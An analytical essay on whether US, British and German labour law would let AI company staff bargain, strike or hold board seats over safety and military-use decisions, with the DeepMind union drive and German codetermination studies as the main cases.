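Under *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), most decisions about AI models are permissive subjects of bargaining, meaning that an employer may refuse to bargain over them. In that case, a New York cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the staff who worked there, although their union wanted to bargain first. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance, but not over the decision itself. For decisions that directly threaten jobs, the Court weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business. It treated choices about product type and design as outside the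 duty to bargain because they affect employment only indirectly.

The table applies these rules to five demands that safety staff might make.

| Demand | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More staff for the safety team | Doubtful | Workload and layoffs are mandatory subjects, but how much to spend on testing is largely a business decision |
| Access for outside auditors | Permissive | It concerns oversight of the product, though rules on punishing staff who talk to auditors are mandatory |
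| Protection against retaliation | Mandatory | Discipline and dismissal are central conditions of employment |
| A veto on releases | Permissive | It concerns the product, and could also make the people who hold it managers |
| Limits on automating research | Doubtful | Replacing employees may require bargaining, but limits meant to slow AI down would not |

The National Labor Relations Board had not ruled on AI layoffs by early 2026, and unions had begun to withdraw novel cases for fear that President Trump's appointees would set a bad precedent. In 1964 the Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees. If a company replaced unionised AI researchers with AI agents, the union would compare the agents to the contractor, and the company would say that it was redesigning its business. Whichever argument prevailed, the company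 would have to bargain over the effects of the layoffs.

Unions have won limits on AI where employers agreed to them. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions. When the news organisation Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, the union took the company to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. An AI company could likewise agree to a veto on releases, and an arbitrator could enforce it while the contract lasted. Once the contract expired, the company could drop the veto immediately because it is a permissive term, but it would have to keep paying the agreed wages, which are a mandatory term, until negotiations broke down.

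### What a strike risks

In October 1935, telegraph operators at Mackay Radio's San Francisco office went on strike, and the company brought in operators from other cities. When the strike collapsed, some of the replacements wanted to stay. Mackay took back most of the strikers but left out five. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled for those five because the company had excluded them for their union activity. The case is famous for the Court's passing remark that an employer need not dismiss replacements to make room for returning strikers.

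Employers may hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions. The strikers remain employees and have a claim to suitable vacancies later, but that may not help someone whose shares were due to vest next month. A strike against the company's breach of the National Labor Relations Act is safer, because those strikers can get their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that security officers at the California offices of several technology companies authorised a strike of this kind in September. The officers work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas.

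The National Labor Relations Act does not protect employees who strike over a demand unrelated to their work, or who keep working on full pay but refuse certain tasks. Alexander imagines OpenAI's researchers jointly refusing to build a model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. If they carried on with their other work, the company could probably fire them for refusing. They would have more legal protection if they stopped work entirely over a related workplace grievance, though the company may well prefer the partial refusal.

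### The Labor Board in late 2026

Employees who rely on the Act depend on the National Labor Relations Board to enforce it. The Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. It had fewer than three for almost a year after President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, in January 2025. Regional offices still held elections and investigated some charges, according to The National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), but the Board could not issue final decisions.

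The Board now has three Republican members and one Democrat, according to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). By custom it overturns precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans have had since August. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, used to represent employers, and nobody can review her refusal to prosecute a charge. She wants the Board to reconsider several rulings that would help AI employees:

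- *McLaren Macomb* (2023) makes it illegal even to offer a severance agreement that broadly waives employees' rights under the Act, as a sweeping non-disparagement clause might.
- *Stericycle* (2023) presumes that a workplace rule is illegal if it has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using those rights, which could apply to broad confidentiality policies.
- *Cemex* (2023) requires an employer to recognise a union with majority support or promptly ask for an election, and to bargain anyway if it breaks the law in a way that undermines the vote. A federal appeals court rejected this rule in March, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor, but that court does not cover California.

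These rulings bind employers until the Board changes them, and the Board has become less independent. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the president may remove Board members without cause, as Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) explains. *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), from the blog Bureaucracy Times, says that the Supreme Court has since ended removal protections for independent agencies. Employees keep their rights under the Act when an AI company changes its chief executive, but the Board may stop enforcing those rights under a new president, or if the company is friendly with the current one.

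The best-reported cases at AI companies involve contractors' staff. Writers and design analysts who worked at Google through the contractor Accenture won union certification in 2023. Google refused to bargain, saying that it wasn't their employer. On 8 April 2026 the Board ruled that Google had broken the law, which also let the company challenge the election in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) reports that within two weeks Google and the union had gone to different appeals courts, each hoping for friendlier judges. The Nation (2025) covers another contractor, GlobalLogic, whose workers support Google's engineers on projects such as its Gemini models. Some GlobalLogic workers took complaints to the Board in 2025.

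### Organising without recognition

Alexander thinks AI researchers can skip most of this. He suggests that two employees put up a sign saying "OpenAI Safety Union", or "OpenAI Research Council" if that sounds less hostile, and start making demands. The Act would protect them as a concerted group. A certified union could force the company to negotiate, but he believes a company facing a walkout by a dozen top researchers will want to negotiate anyway. He expects AI employees to seek neither certification nor voluntary recognition.

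An informal group has an advantage over a certified union because it can ask for whatever it likes, whereas the union would break the law if it refused to sign a contract until the company gave it a veto on releases. Alexander also argues that many safety issues are workplace issues too, and suggests starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs because it might attract colleagues who don't worry about AI risk. His other demands include a deadline for hiring outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and openness about how a company divides its computing power.

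He wants employees who trust their executives to organise as well. Executives find it hard to make believable promises when nobody inside the company can hold them to their word, and a staff group could raise a fuss if they broke it. (He also hopes that groups at rival companies could agree on joint limits, which raises antitrust problems.)

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the closest to such an organisation. According to The Irish Times, it began as a skunk works, a small project outside the usual channels, to create "stronger safeguards". Alexander says it already supports employees who want to organise and is looking into other models for organising. For now, it is more a source of help than a bargaining body.

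Alexander's plan rests on his claim that AI researchers are so scarce that they hardly need legal protection. Some evidence supports this. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. OpenAI's employees also got Altman reinstated in 2023 without help from labour law.

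OpenAI fired its three safety researchers even though they were scarce too. Balesni says the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that more people would follow "unless the employees take a stand now", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Soon after the dismissals, thezvi noted that people at OpenAI were not commenting on them.

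Three people are easier to fire than several dozen, as Alexander could reply, and he himself uses the case as an argument for organising. But every group of several dozen starts with three or four people, who need legal protection most because the company can still manage without them.

The law may not protect the staff who are hardest to replace. A dozen top researchers will probably include several team leaders with power over hiring and pay, and the company could lawfully fire those supervisors for joining. Alexander doesn't discuss this. A junior tester is more likely to be protected by the Act, but is probably easier to replace.

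The LessWrong post adds that many researchers depend on work visas or have a lot of money in unvested shares. Commenters reply that a union contract can prohibit dismissal without good reason, provide help with immigration, and let shares keep vesting during a strike. These terms are possible, but employees have to win the contract first. The post's author became somewhat more optimistic after the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig disputed much of the argument.

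The author suggests that, instead of forming a union, employees sign an agreement to resign if the company crosses certain red lines. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the company only how many had signed. The pledge would be more convincing than an open letter if people expected the signatories to honour it. The author admits that a company could study the red lines for loopholes, and that few people would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach.

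Alexander is right that the law adds less than one might think, although this is partly because its penalties are so weak. The Board can order a company to reinstate a researcher and pay her lost wages, minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime. If she was paid $600,000 a year and found an equally well-paid job after three months, the company would owe her about $150,000, perhaps years later. The more sought-after she is, the sooner she finds work and the less the company owes. In the earlier bargaining model, this penalty is far too small to change a large company's decision.

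Scarcity is still a poor substitute for a certified union if employees want lasting leverage. Alexander himself warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year. An informal group would then have very little to threaten the company with. A certified union could still make the company bargain over severance before the researchers left, though by then it would be too late to bargain over the models.

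## The union drive at Google DeepMind and British recognition law

Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are trying to form the first recognised union at a frontier AI company. In April 2026 Parliament made recognition easier to win, so a fairly small group of supporters could succeed. But the law only requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and these employees' demands are mostly about other matters.

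### From layoffs to military contracts

According to *Google Workers*, from the Communication Workers Union (CWU), staff at Google's British offices began organising after the mass layoffs of early 2023. They formed a committee and pressed the company to follow British redundancy law, with backing from the CWU and Unite, a large general union. In August 2024 the two unions launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google UK, as the Unite London Digital & Tech branch (2024) announced.

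The union drive at DeepMind started over the company's principles. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, dates its start to February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. A year later, staff demonstrated outside the London office with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, helped organise the protest.

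In the spring of 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to ask Google for recognition, and 98% said yes. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* places the vote in April, when staff had heard that a Pentagon deal was close. The union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May. The union did not say how many votes were cast, and its members could be expected to favour recognition. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was fair, since most employees had not had a chance to vote.

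The two unions then wrote to Google and gave it ten working days to respond. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the staff wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the pledge against weapons and surveillance tools
- an independent ethics oversight body
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds

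Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, a period they could agree to extend. They had still not reached an agreement nearly six months later. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman said the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

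On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes. The organisers told colleagues that they expected a ballot in the coming months. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff would vote "soon". Neither her article nor Bot Mutiny's mentions the Committee ordering a ballot, so the vote is expected but may not have been scheduled yet. In one recognition case in 2025, the Committee took about three weeks to accept the union's application, and then the two sides could not agree on which workers it should cover. At that pace, DeepMind's staff would vote in 2027.

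The unions have usually referred to "at least" or "over" 1,000 staff, and WIRED gives roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which she also describes as the size of the whole office. She may be counting people the application leaves out, or the workforce may have grown. If the unit covers only product-focused roles, it might exclude safety staff such as researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour.

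### How a British union wins recognition

A union first asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined bargaining unit. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, provided the employer has at least 21 workers.

The Committee then decides whether to accept the application. Until 6 April 2026, a union had to show that at least 10% of the unit had joined and that a majority would probably favour recognition. It usually showed majority support with a petition. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished the majority test from that date but kept the 10% requirement. In a unit of 1,000, the unions need 100 members. Google can dispute their estimate, but it doesn't get to see who has joined.

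Next, the employer and the union try to agree on the unit. If they can't, the Committee decides, and it must consider above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It settled 13 such disputes in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine. Google might argue for a larger unit that includes people elsewhere in the company who work on the same products. That could reasonably describe how Google runs its AI work, and it would also dilute the union's support. Another change, due to take effect before the end of 2026, fixes the size of the unit on the day the Committee receives the application, so that an employer can't dilute support by hiring.

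A union that has signed up more than half of a bargaining unit can ask for recognition without a ballot. Sixteen applications succeeded this way in the year to March 2026, while 11 went to a vote. The unions at DeepMind have asked for a ballot, which suggests that fewer than half the staff have joined, although organisers may also want the authority of winning a vote.

An independent person runs the ballot in secret. Before April, the union needed a majority of the votes cast and also the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit. The 40% rule has gone. In a unit of 1,000, the change works like this:

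| Votes cast | Yes votes needed before 6 April 2026 | Yes votes needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400, so the union could not win | 151 |
| 500 | 400 | 251 |
| 700 | 400 | 351 |
| 900 | 451 | 451 |

The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope for a turnout of just over half, with a majority in favour. In a unit of 1,200, that could mean as few as 301 votes out of 601. The old rules required 480 votes in favour. A union that won with 301 votes would have the same legal rights as one that won with 900, but Google would know that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for it, and would take a strike threat less seriously.

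Even 301 votes may be hard to win. Only about 240 DeepMind staff signed the April letter against classified military work, and some of them work outside Britain. But signing a letter to the chief executive takes more courage than voting in secret, so more staff may support the union than signed the letter.

If the Committee imposed recognition, Google would generally have to wait three years before it could apply to end it, even under a new chief executive. Few arrangements for employee voice at AI companies have lasted that long against management's wishes.

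### Pay, hours and holidays

After a union wins recognition, it and the employer have to agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the Committee imposes a procedure with meetings and deadlines, and a court can order the employer to follow it. The employer still doesn't have to agree to any proposal. The procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides choose a wider agenda.

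This list suits DeepMind's staff poorly, because they are well paid and their main complaint is about who uses their work. They want a collective agreement that lets them refuse projects such as automated killing or surveillance of civilians, and the email they sent to colleagues in November asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, management argues that staff may legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

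Management is right about what the law can force it to negotiate. The unions seem to have understood this from the start, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining on exactly those three subjects, and the unions' list of common questions included whether that was "too limiting". But the limit applies only to what the Committee can impose, and Google can still choose to negotiate about military work.

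Judges have read the three subjects (pay, hours and holidays) fairly broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal allowed the pilots' union to bargain with the airline Jet2 over rostering, because rosters relate to hours. By the same reasoning, a union at DeepMind could probably raise the hours testers must work before a launch. The union would find it much harder to argue that a contract with the Pentagon relates to hours.

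Recognition also requires the employer to disclose information that the union needs for bargaining, and to consult the union before making 20 or more people redundant within 90 days. If AI took over much of the research and the company planned redundancies on that scale, it would have to consult the union but could still go ahead afterwards.

### What Google could agree to

Google could grant the right to refuse more easily than the other three demands. It would keep its military contracts, and employees who objected to them would do other work. The right to refuse resembles the conscience clauses that let British doctors decline to take part in abortions, where the patient can see another doctor.

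Deciding what counts as a military project is difficult. Engadget notes that the models the Pentagon uses come from the unified team behind Gemini, which includes DeepMind staff. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for both doctors and drone operators. If the right to refuse covers only work done specially for an army, most of the people who object will never have a chance to use it. But employees could refuse the company's core work if the right covers anything an army might use, and Google would be very unlikely to sign that.

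A narrow right would still help someone whose manager moves her onto a targeting project. It would do little to stop the project, because Google could give the work to a colleague in London or California who doesn't object.

British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract unless it says in writing that it is. However, some of its terms can become part of each employee's own contract, and a court can enforce those. A right to refuse certain work would fit naturally into an individual contract, but a promise to set up an ethics body would not. DeepMind's founders have already seen one such body fail. The unions would therefore do well to ask for the ethics body in an agreement that says it is legally binding and sets out who appoints the body's members and how often they meet.

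Google has some reason to settle. Steinhorn reports that it has had no layoffs at DeepMind in years and worries about people leaving. Employees told her that managers had been "timid" towards the union since Liguori publicised her contract's lifetime ban on criticising the company. The organisers want to act before employers can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable, in line with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about temporary power. But Google can wait for the ballot, because it will have conceded nothing if the union loses and will only have to discuss pay, hours and holidays if the union wins.

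### When a strike would be lawful

Employees can also strike for things the Committee cannot impose. A British union can call a strike without being recognised, but it must first win a postal ballot of the members it wants to call out and give the employer at least ten days' notice. If the strike is lawful, the employer can't sue the union for the resulting losses, and dismissing someone for taking part is automatically unfair.

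One DeepMind employee told The National that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop working on improvements to Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). American labour law doesn't protect such a refusal, but a British union can lawfully organise one as "action short of a strike". The employer may still withhold pay from people who do only part of their job. Liguori now thinks staff should have gone on strike in 2026.

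The harder condition is that there must be a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects listed in a 1992 act. These include terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, discipline, and the recognition of a union to negotiate about these things. A strike for recognition would therefore probably qualify, but a strike to make Google cancel its contracts with the Israeli government or the Pentagon probably would not, because the aim is political and the staff's employer in London presumably didn't negotiate the contracts.

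*BBC v Hearn* (1977) closely resembles the DeepMind case. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute and blocked the action. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the disagreement could have become a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

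That is almost exactly what DeepMind's staff are asking for in a right to refuse. Relying on it would be risky, though. In 1982 a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term about it. The unions' best answer is that the work an employee has to do is plainly a condition of her employment. Google could point to the banners and public statements about Gaza. It would not need to win a full trial to block a strike, because judges decide whether to do so at a short early hearing.

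Safety staff may have an easier case than the opponents of military work. In 1993 teachers boycotted new national tests for schoolchildren. Many of them objected to government education policy, and a London council argued that this was the real reason for the boycott. The Court of Appeal found that the dispute was mainly about the extra hours the tests required, and allowed the boycott. Testers who refused to sign off a model after four days, saying the job takes two weeks, could make a similar argument about workload. The argument would be weaker if they said publicly that they wanted to slow down AI.

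### Rockstar, Meta and the Prospect agreements

The unions can learn from a recent defeat at Rockstar Games, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* series. In November 2026, its staff voted against union recognition by a large majority on a high turnout. The company had dismissed more than 30 people the year before, but any sympathy this won the union was not enough to win the vote. Rockstar attributed the dismissals to leaks of confidential information, while union organisers said the workers were dismissed for organising.

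Suppose that in a unit of 1,000, 700 people voted against recognition and 230 voted in favour. The union would lose under both the old rules and the new ones. But under the new rules, those 230 supporters could win if fewer than 230 opponents voted. Before April, an employee who didn't vote made it harder for the union to reach 40%, so low turnout could help a company. Now a company needs opponents of recognition to vote, and Google has good reason to encourage everyone at DeepMind to do so.

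The Rockstar result is weak evidence of how DeepMind's staff will vote, because the grievances are different. A game developer who trusts her employer on pay may have nothing in common with a researcher who thinks hers has broken a promise about weapons. The result is better evidence that highly skilled staff may reject a union even when they care enough to vote, and that 98% support among CWU members at DeepMind is not grounds for confidence about the staff vote.

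Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other professionals, has taken a gentler approach and reached access agreements with Meta and Google. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that the Google agreement gives Prospect the right to speak to the company's British staff. Prospect announced the agreement days after new rules gave unions a way to seek access to workplaces and let the Committee settle disagreements. The agreement doesn't show that Google has become more favourable to unions, since it might have had to let one in anyway. Access lets Prospect recruit members but doesn't oblige Google to negotiate with it.

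The agreement could matter more if it led to recognition, because an employer's existing recognition deal with one union can block another union's application for any of the same workers. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld a decision that let the Mirror newspaper group exclude the National Union of Journalists because the group had already recognised a rival union. The NUJ had strong support on the group's sports desks, where the rival had at most one member. The 2025 act stops employers from blocking applications through a deal with a union they control, if they sign it after receiving a request for recognition. Prospect is independent, so a deal with it could still block the CWU and Unite if Google signed one before the Committee accepted their application. Nothing suggests that Google or Prospect is planning this.

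Losing the ballot is the more immediate danger. A union that loses can't apply again for substantially the same group of workers for three years. The same generally applies to a union that withdraws after the Committee has accepted its application. If the CWU and Unite lost a ballot at DeepMind in early 2027, they would have to wait until 2030, when DeepMind's researchers may be much easier to replace.

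## Works councils and employee seats on the board

In Germany, DeepMind's staff could get a say without winning a recognition ballot. Employees of any private workplace with at least five staff may elect a works council, and the employer must deal with it. According to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, electing a council is optional, so a workplace where nobody calls an election has none. Larger companies must also give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Works councils can veto some decisions, mostly about working conditions. Decisions about products belong to the executives and the supervisory board, where the shareholders' side can outvote the employees' side.

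### What a works council can block

German works councils gained their powers in stages. Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025) traces their rights to information and consultation to a law of 1920, and their right to block certain decisions to the Works Constitution Act of 1972. These are the main rights under that act today:

| Right | Examples | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
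| Information | Investment plans, staffing plans, new production methods | The employer decides |
| Consultation | New working methods, including the use of AI, and every dismissal | The employer decides, but a dismissal without consultation is void |
| Consent on limited grounds | Hiring and transfers | The employer can ask a labour court to override the council |
| Codetermination | Daily hours, overtime, devices that monitor staff, bonus rules | A conciliation committee decides |

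The employer and the council each choose the same number of members for the conciliation committee and agree on an independent chair, who breaks ties. If they can't agree on a chair, a labour court picks one. The council may not call a strike.

Suppose a company in Munich wants to release a model in three weeks and its testers object. Its works council has a right to hear about the company's production plans, but it cannot stop the release. If the testers had to work weekends to finish, though, the company would need the council's agreement to the overtime. That gives the council some influence over the release date, but it is an awkward tool for safety, because a company that can't get the overtime may do less testing.

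The rules on dismissal would have helped the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 a little more. A German employer must give the works council its reasons before dismissing anyone, so OpenAI would have had to explain its decision to the council. The council could not have vetoed the dismissals, and it would have had three days to object if OpenAI had fired the researchers without notice. If one of the three had sat on the council, OpenAI would have needed consent from the council or a court to fire that person without notice.

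An employer that withholds information from the council faces only a fine, of up to €10,000, while a council member who reveals a trade secret can go to prison for a year.

Works councils have weaker rights in organisations that have mainly scientific, educational or charitable aims, or that publish news or opinion. The employer need not share its financial and investment plans, and other council rights do not apply where they conflict with the organisation's purpose. The law on equal board seats exempts these organisations completely. An AI company might call itself a research laboratory to claim the exemption, but its case would be weak if it earned its money by selling models. A nonprofit that tests other companies' models would have a better case, so employees of outside evaluators could end up with less voice than employees of the companies they evaluate.

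### Who wins a vote on the board

Germany has three systems of employee board representation, as Eurofound's *700 companies covered by 1976 Co-determination Act* explains. The One-Third Participation Act (*Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2004) now governs the system for the smallest companies. The metalworkers' union IG Metall describes the coal and steel rules in *Laws on employee co-determination in German companies* (2018).

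| Type of company | Employee side's seats | Who decides if the two sides vote as blocs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 and up to 2,000 employees | One-third | The shareholders' side, which has a majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose |
| Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Equal to the shareholders' side | A neutral member |

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives shareholders and employees six board seats each in a company with up to 10,000 employees, eight each with up to 20,000, and ten each above that. On the largest boards, the employees' ten seats go to seven employees, including one from the executive staff, and three union representatives.

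The board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair. If no candidate gets it, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the employees' side picks the deputy. If the two sides then tie 10–10 over releasing a model, the board votes again, and if it ties again, the chair gets a second vote.

Employees' representatives on the board can delay the appointment of an executive but can't block it. An appointment needs two-thirds of the board at first. If it falls short, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate. An ordinary majority is then enough, and the chair can break a tie. The employees' side can therefore hold up a new chief executive for some weeks, which may be long enough to win a concession.

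The coal and steel law of 1951 gives employees much more power, because the shareholders need the neutral member's vote to defeat them. Under that law, the board also can't appoint the labour director, the executive responsible for staff, against the wishes of most employee representatives. The 1976 act requires a labour director too, but the shareholders' side can impose one. IG Metall complained in March 2026 that shareholders' representatives too often used the chair's second vote instead of seeking agreement, and asked for that vote to be abolished.

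Executives run the business and the supervisory board mostly oversees them, so the board might never vote on a model release. But German company law requires a list of transactions that need the board's approval, and an AI company could add the release of its most powerful models to that list.

### Why companies offer too little voice

*An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995) offers an explanation for why a law has to impose works councils even if they are good for companies. Employees know things that managers don't, so giving them some power improves decisions and raises the total gain that owners and employees share. Too much power lowers the total because managers lose control. But the employees' share grows with their power, so owners, who care only about what is left for them, would give a council less power than would maximize the total.

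Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars:

| Council's power | Total gain | Employees' share | Employees get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No council | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Information only | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Consent on some matters | 120 | 35% | 42 | 78 |
| Veto over most decisions | 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 |

The total is highest when some matters require employees' consent. The owners would give the council only information, while the employees would prefer a broad veto. If any council also cost $5 million a year to run, the total with an information-only council would be $105 million, and the owners' three-quarters share would be $78.75 million. The owners get $80 million with no council, so they wouldn't create one, even though a council with more power would still raise the total to $115 million.

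In general terms, let *x* be the council's power, *R*(*x*) the total gain and τ(*x*) the employees' share. The owners choose *x* to maximise (1 − τ(*x*))*R*(*x*), which gives

*R*′(*x*) = τ′(*x*)*R*(*x*) / (1 − τ(*x*))

The right-hand side is positive, so the total would still be rising at the point where the owners stop adding power.

Employees could in principle accept lower pay in exchange for a stronger council. In the table, moving from information to consent costs the owners $4.5 million and gives employees $14.5 million, so both sides would gain if employees accepted $8 million less in pay. Freeman and Lazear rule out such deals by assumption. AI researchers could afford such a deal better than most people, but they would be foolish to give up pay for a council that the next chief executive could abolish.

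American companies have abolished such councils before. Freeman and Lazear describe councils that employers set up in the 1920s, which at their peak covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Many managers believed in them. But when business worsened, many firms took back the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs on their own authority. Most councils were gone within about a decade.

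Consultation also takes time. In one of Freeman and Lazear's examples, a team that stops to confer gets one attempt at a problem instead of two. Conferring is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 29% to 50%, because two attempts at 29% each have a slightly less than 50% chance of producing at least one success. An AI company in a close race might accept the delay for a decision about training, where testers know things the executives don't. It would gain much less from consulting on something both sides already understand.

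Freeman and Lazear think works councils work best where unions and employers settle most pay for a whole industry, because a council then has less to gain by using its powers to bargain for money. Even in Germany, managers described councils that had traded their legal rights over holiday dates for extra pay. AI companies set pay themselves, so a staff council could be tempted to trade its objection to a release for a bonus.

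The other problem is that the total gain covers only the company's owners and employees. A council that maximised it would approve a release that earned them $50 million even if it imposed an expected $200 million of harm on everyone else.

### What the studies measured

Opponents of codetermination fear that employees on the board will push up wages, leading owners to invest less. Until recently this was hard to check. CEPR's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* (2021) explains that most European countries introduced or extended employee representation in the 1960s and 1970s, before researchers had modern administrative data.

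A 1994 reform in Germany allowed an unusually clean test of the effects of employee seats on the board. Until then, nearly all new stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board. The reform exempted corporations with fewer than 500 employees if they were founded after August 1994, but kept the rule for older ones. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the change. They estimated that board representation raised wages by 0.4% to 2.3%, too little to distinguish reliably from no effect. Employees' share of income didn't measurably rise either, and capital investment was, if anything, higher at companies with employee directors.

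In 1991, Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below that size before and after the law. Productivity and the companies' chances of survival rose slightly. The number of people who quit did not change, although Hirschman expected employees with a voice to be less likely to leave. Finnish representatives held only a small minority of seats, so perhaps staff didn't feel that they had gained much voice.

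Christine Blandhol and three colleagues found that workers at Norwegian companies with employee directors earned more and had steadier incomes. But those companies were also larger and had more union members. After accounting for size and union membership, the researchers found that employee directors made little or no difference.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found that codetermination had no effect or small positive effects. One of their explanations is that most codetermination laws give employees little authority. Research on works councils is somewhat more favourable. In *Nonunion Employee Representation*, Jirjahn and Smith (2017) found generally positive effects in Germany, though these varied with circumstances. The studies are good evidence that an AI company could add a few employee directors without deterring investment,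 but poor evidence about the effects of an employee veto, since hardly any of the companies studied had given employees one.

These studies also provide almost no evidence about public safety. The researchers measured wages, investment and quits because tax and payroll records contain them. If an employee director delayed a dangerous product by a month, the delay would appear in the data, if at all, as slightly lower revenue. Disasters are also too rare for this method to detect an effect on them. Suppose 500 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and employee directors halve that chance. Over ten years, there would be on average about five disasters without employee directors and two or three with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

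### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen is the strongest counterexample to the idea that employee directors will protect the public. The company had employee directors, yet it sold about 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

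Few employees anywhere had more power over a large company than Volkswagen's, who held half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which owned a fifth of the voting shares and cared strongly about local jobs, held two more. A special law, which the 1976 Codetermination Act leaves untouched, also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employees' side can block such a decision without any allies.

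None of this stopped the fraud. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement that some engineers objected in 2006 and that a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. There is no public evidence that the employee directors knew. The engineers who knew had no safe way to tell them, and the directors' special veto covered decisions about factories but not about engines.

Charles Elson, an American professor of corporate governance, and two colleagues argued soon afterwards that codetermination was partly to blame for Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because employee directors cared more about jobs than about supervising managers. They may be right, but the shareholders' directors missed the fraud too. Cummins, an American engine maker without employee directors, agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over claims that it had also fitted devices to defeat emissions tests. Codetermination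 probably didn't cause Volkswagen's fraud, but it didn't prevent it either, even though employees had half the board seats and some of their colleagues knew about the fraud.

A scandal at Volkswagen showed how a company can use secret payments to win over employees' representatives. Managers paid the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, nearly €2 million in hidden bonuses, and a court sent him to prison in 2008. German law makes it a crime to favour council members because of their office. An AI company's staff would need a similar ban that covers share awards, since a generous grant to a troublesome representative could look like ordinary pay.

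### Proposals for AI companies

The second chamber that Ferreras proposes would remove the shareholders' casting vote. If each chamber had ten members, six employee representatives could stop a release, which even ten employee representatives could not do on a German board.

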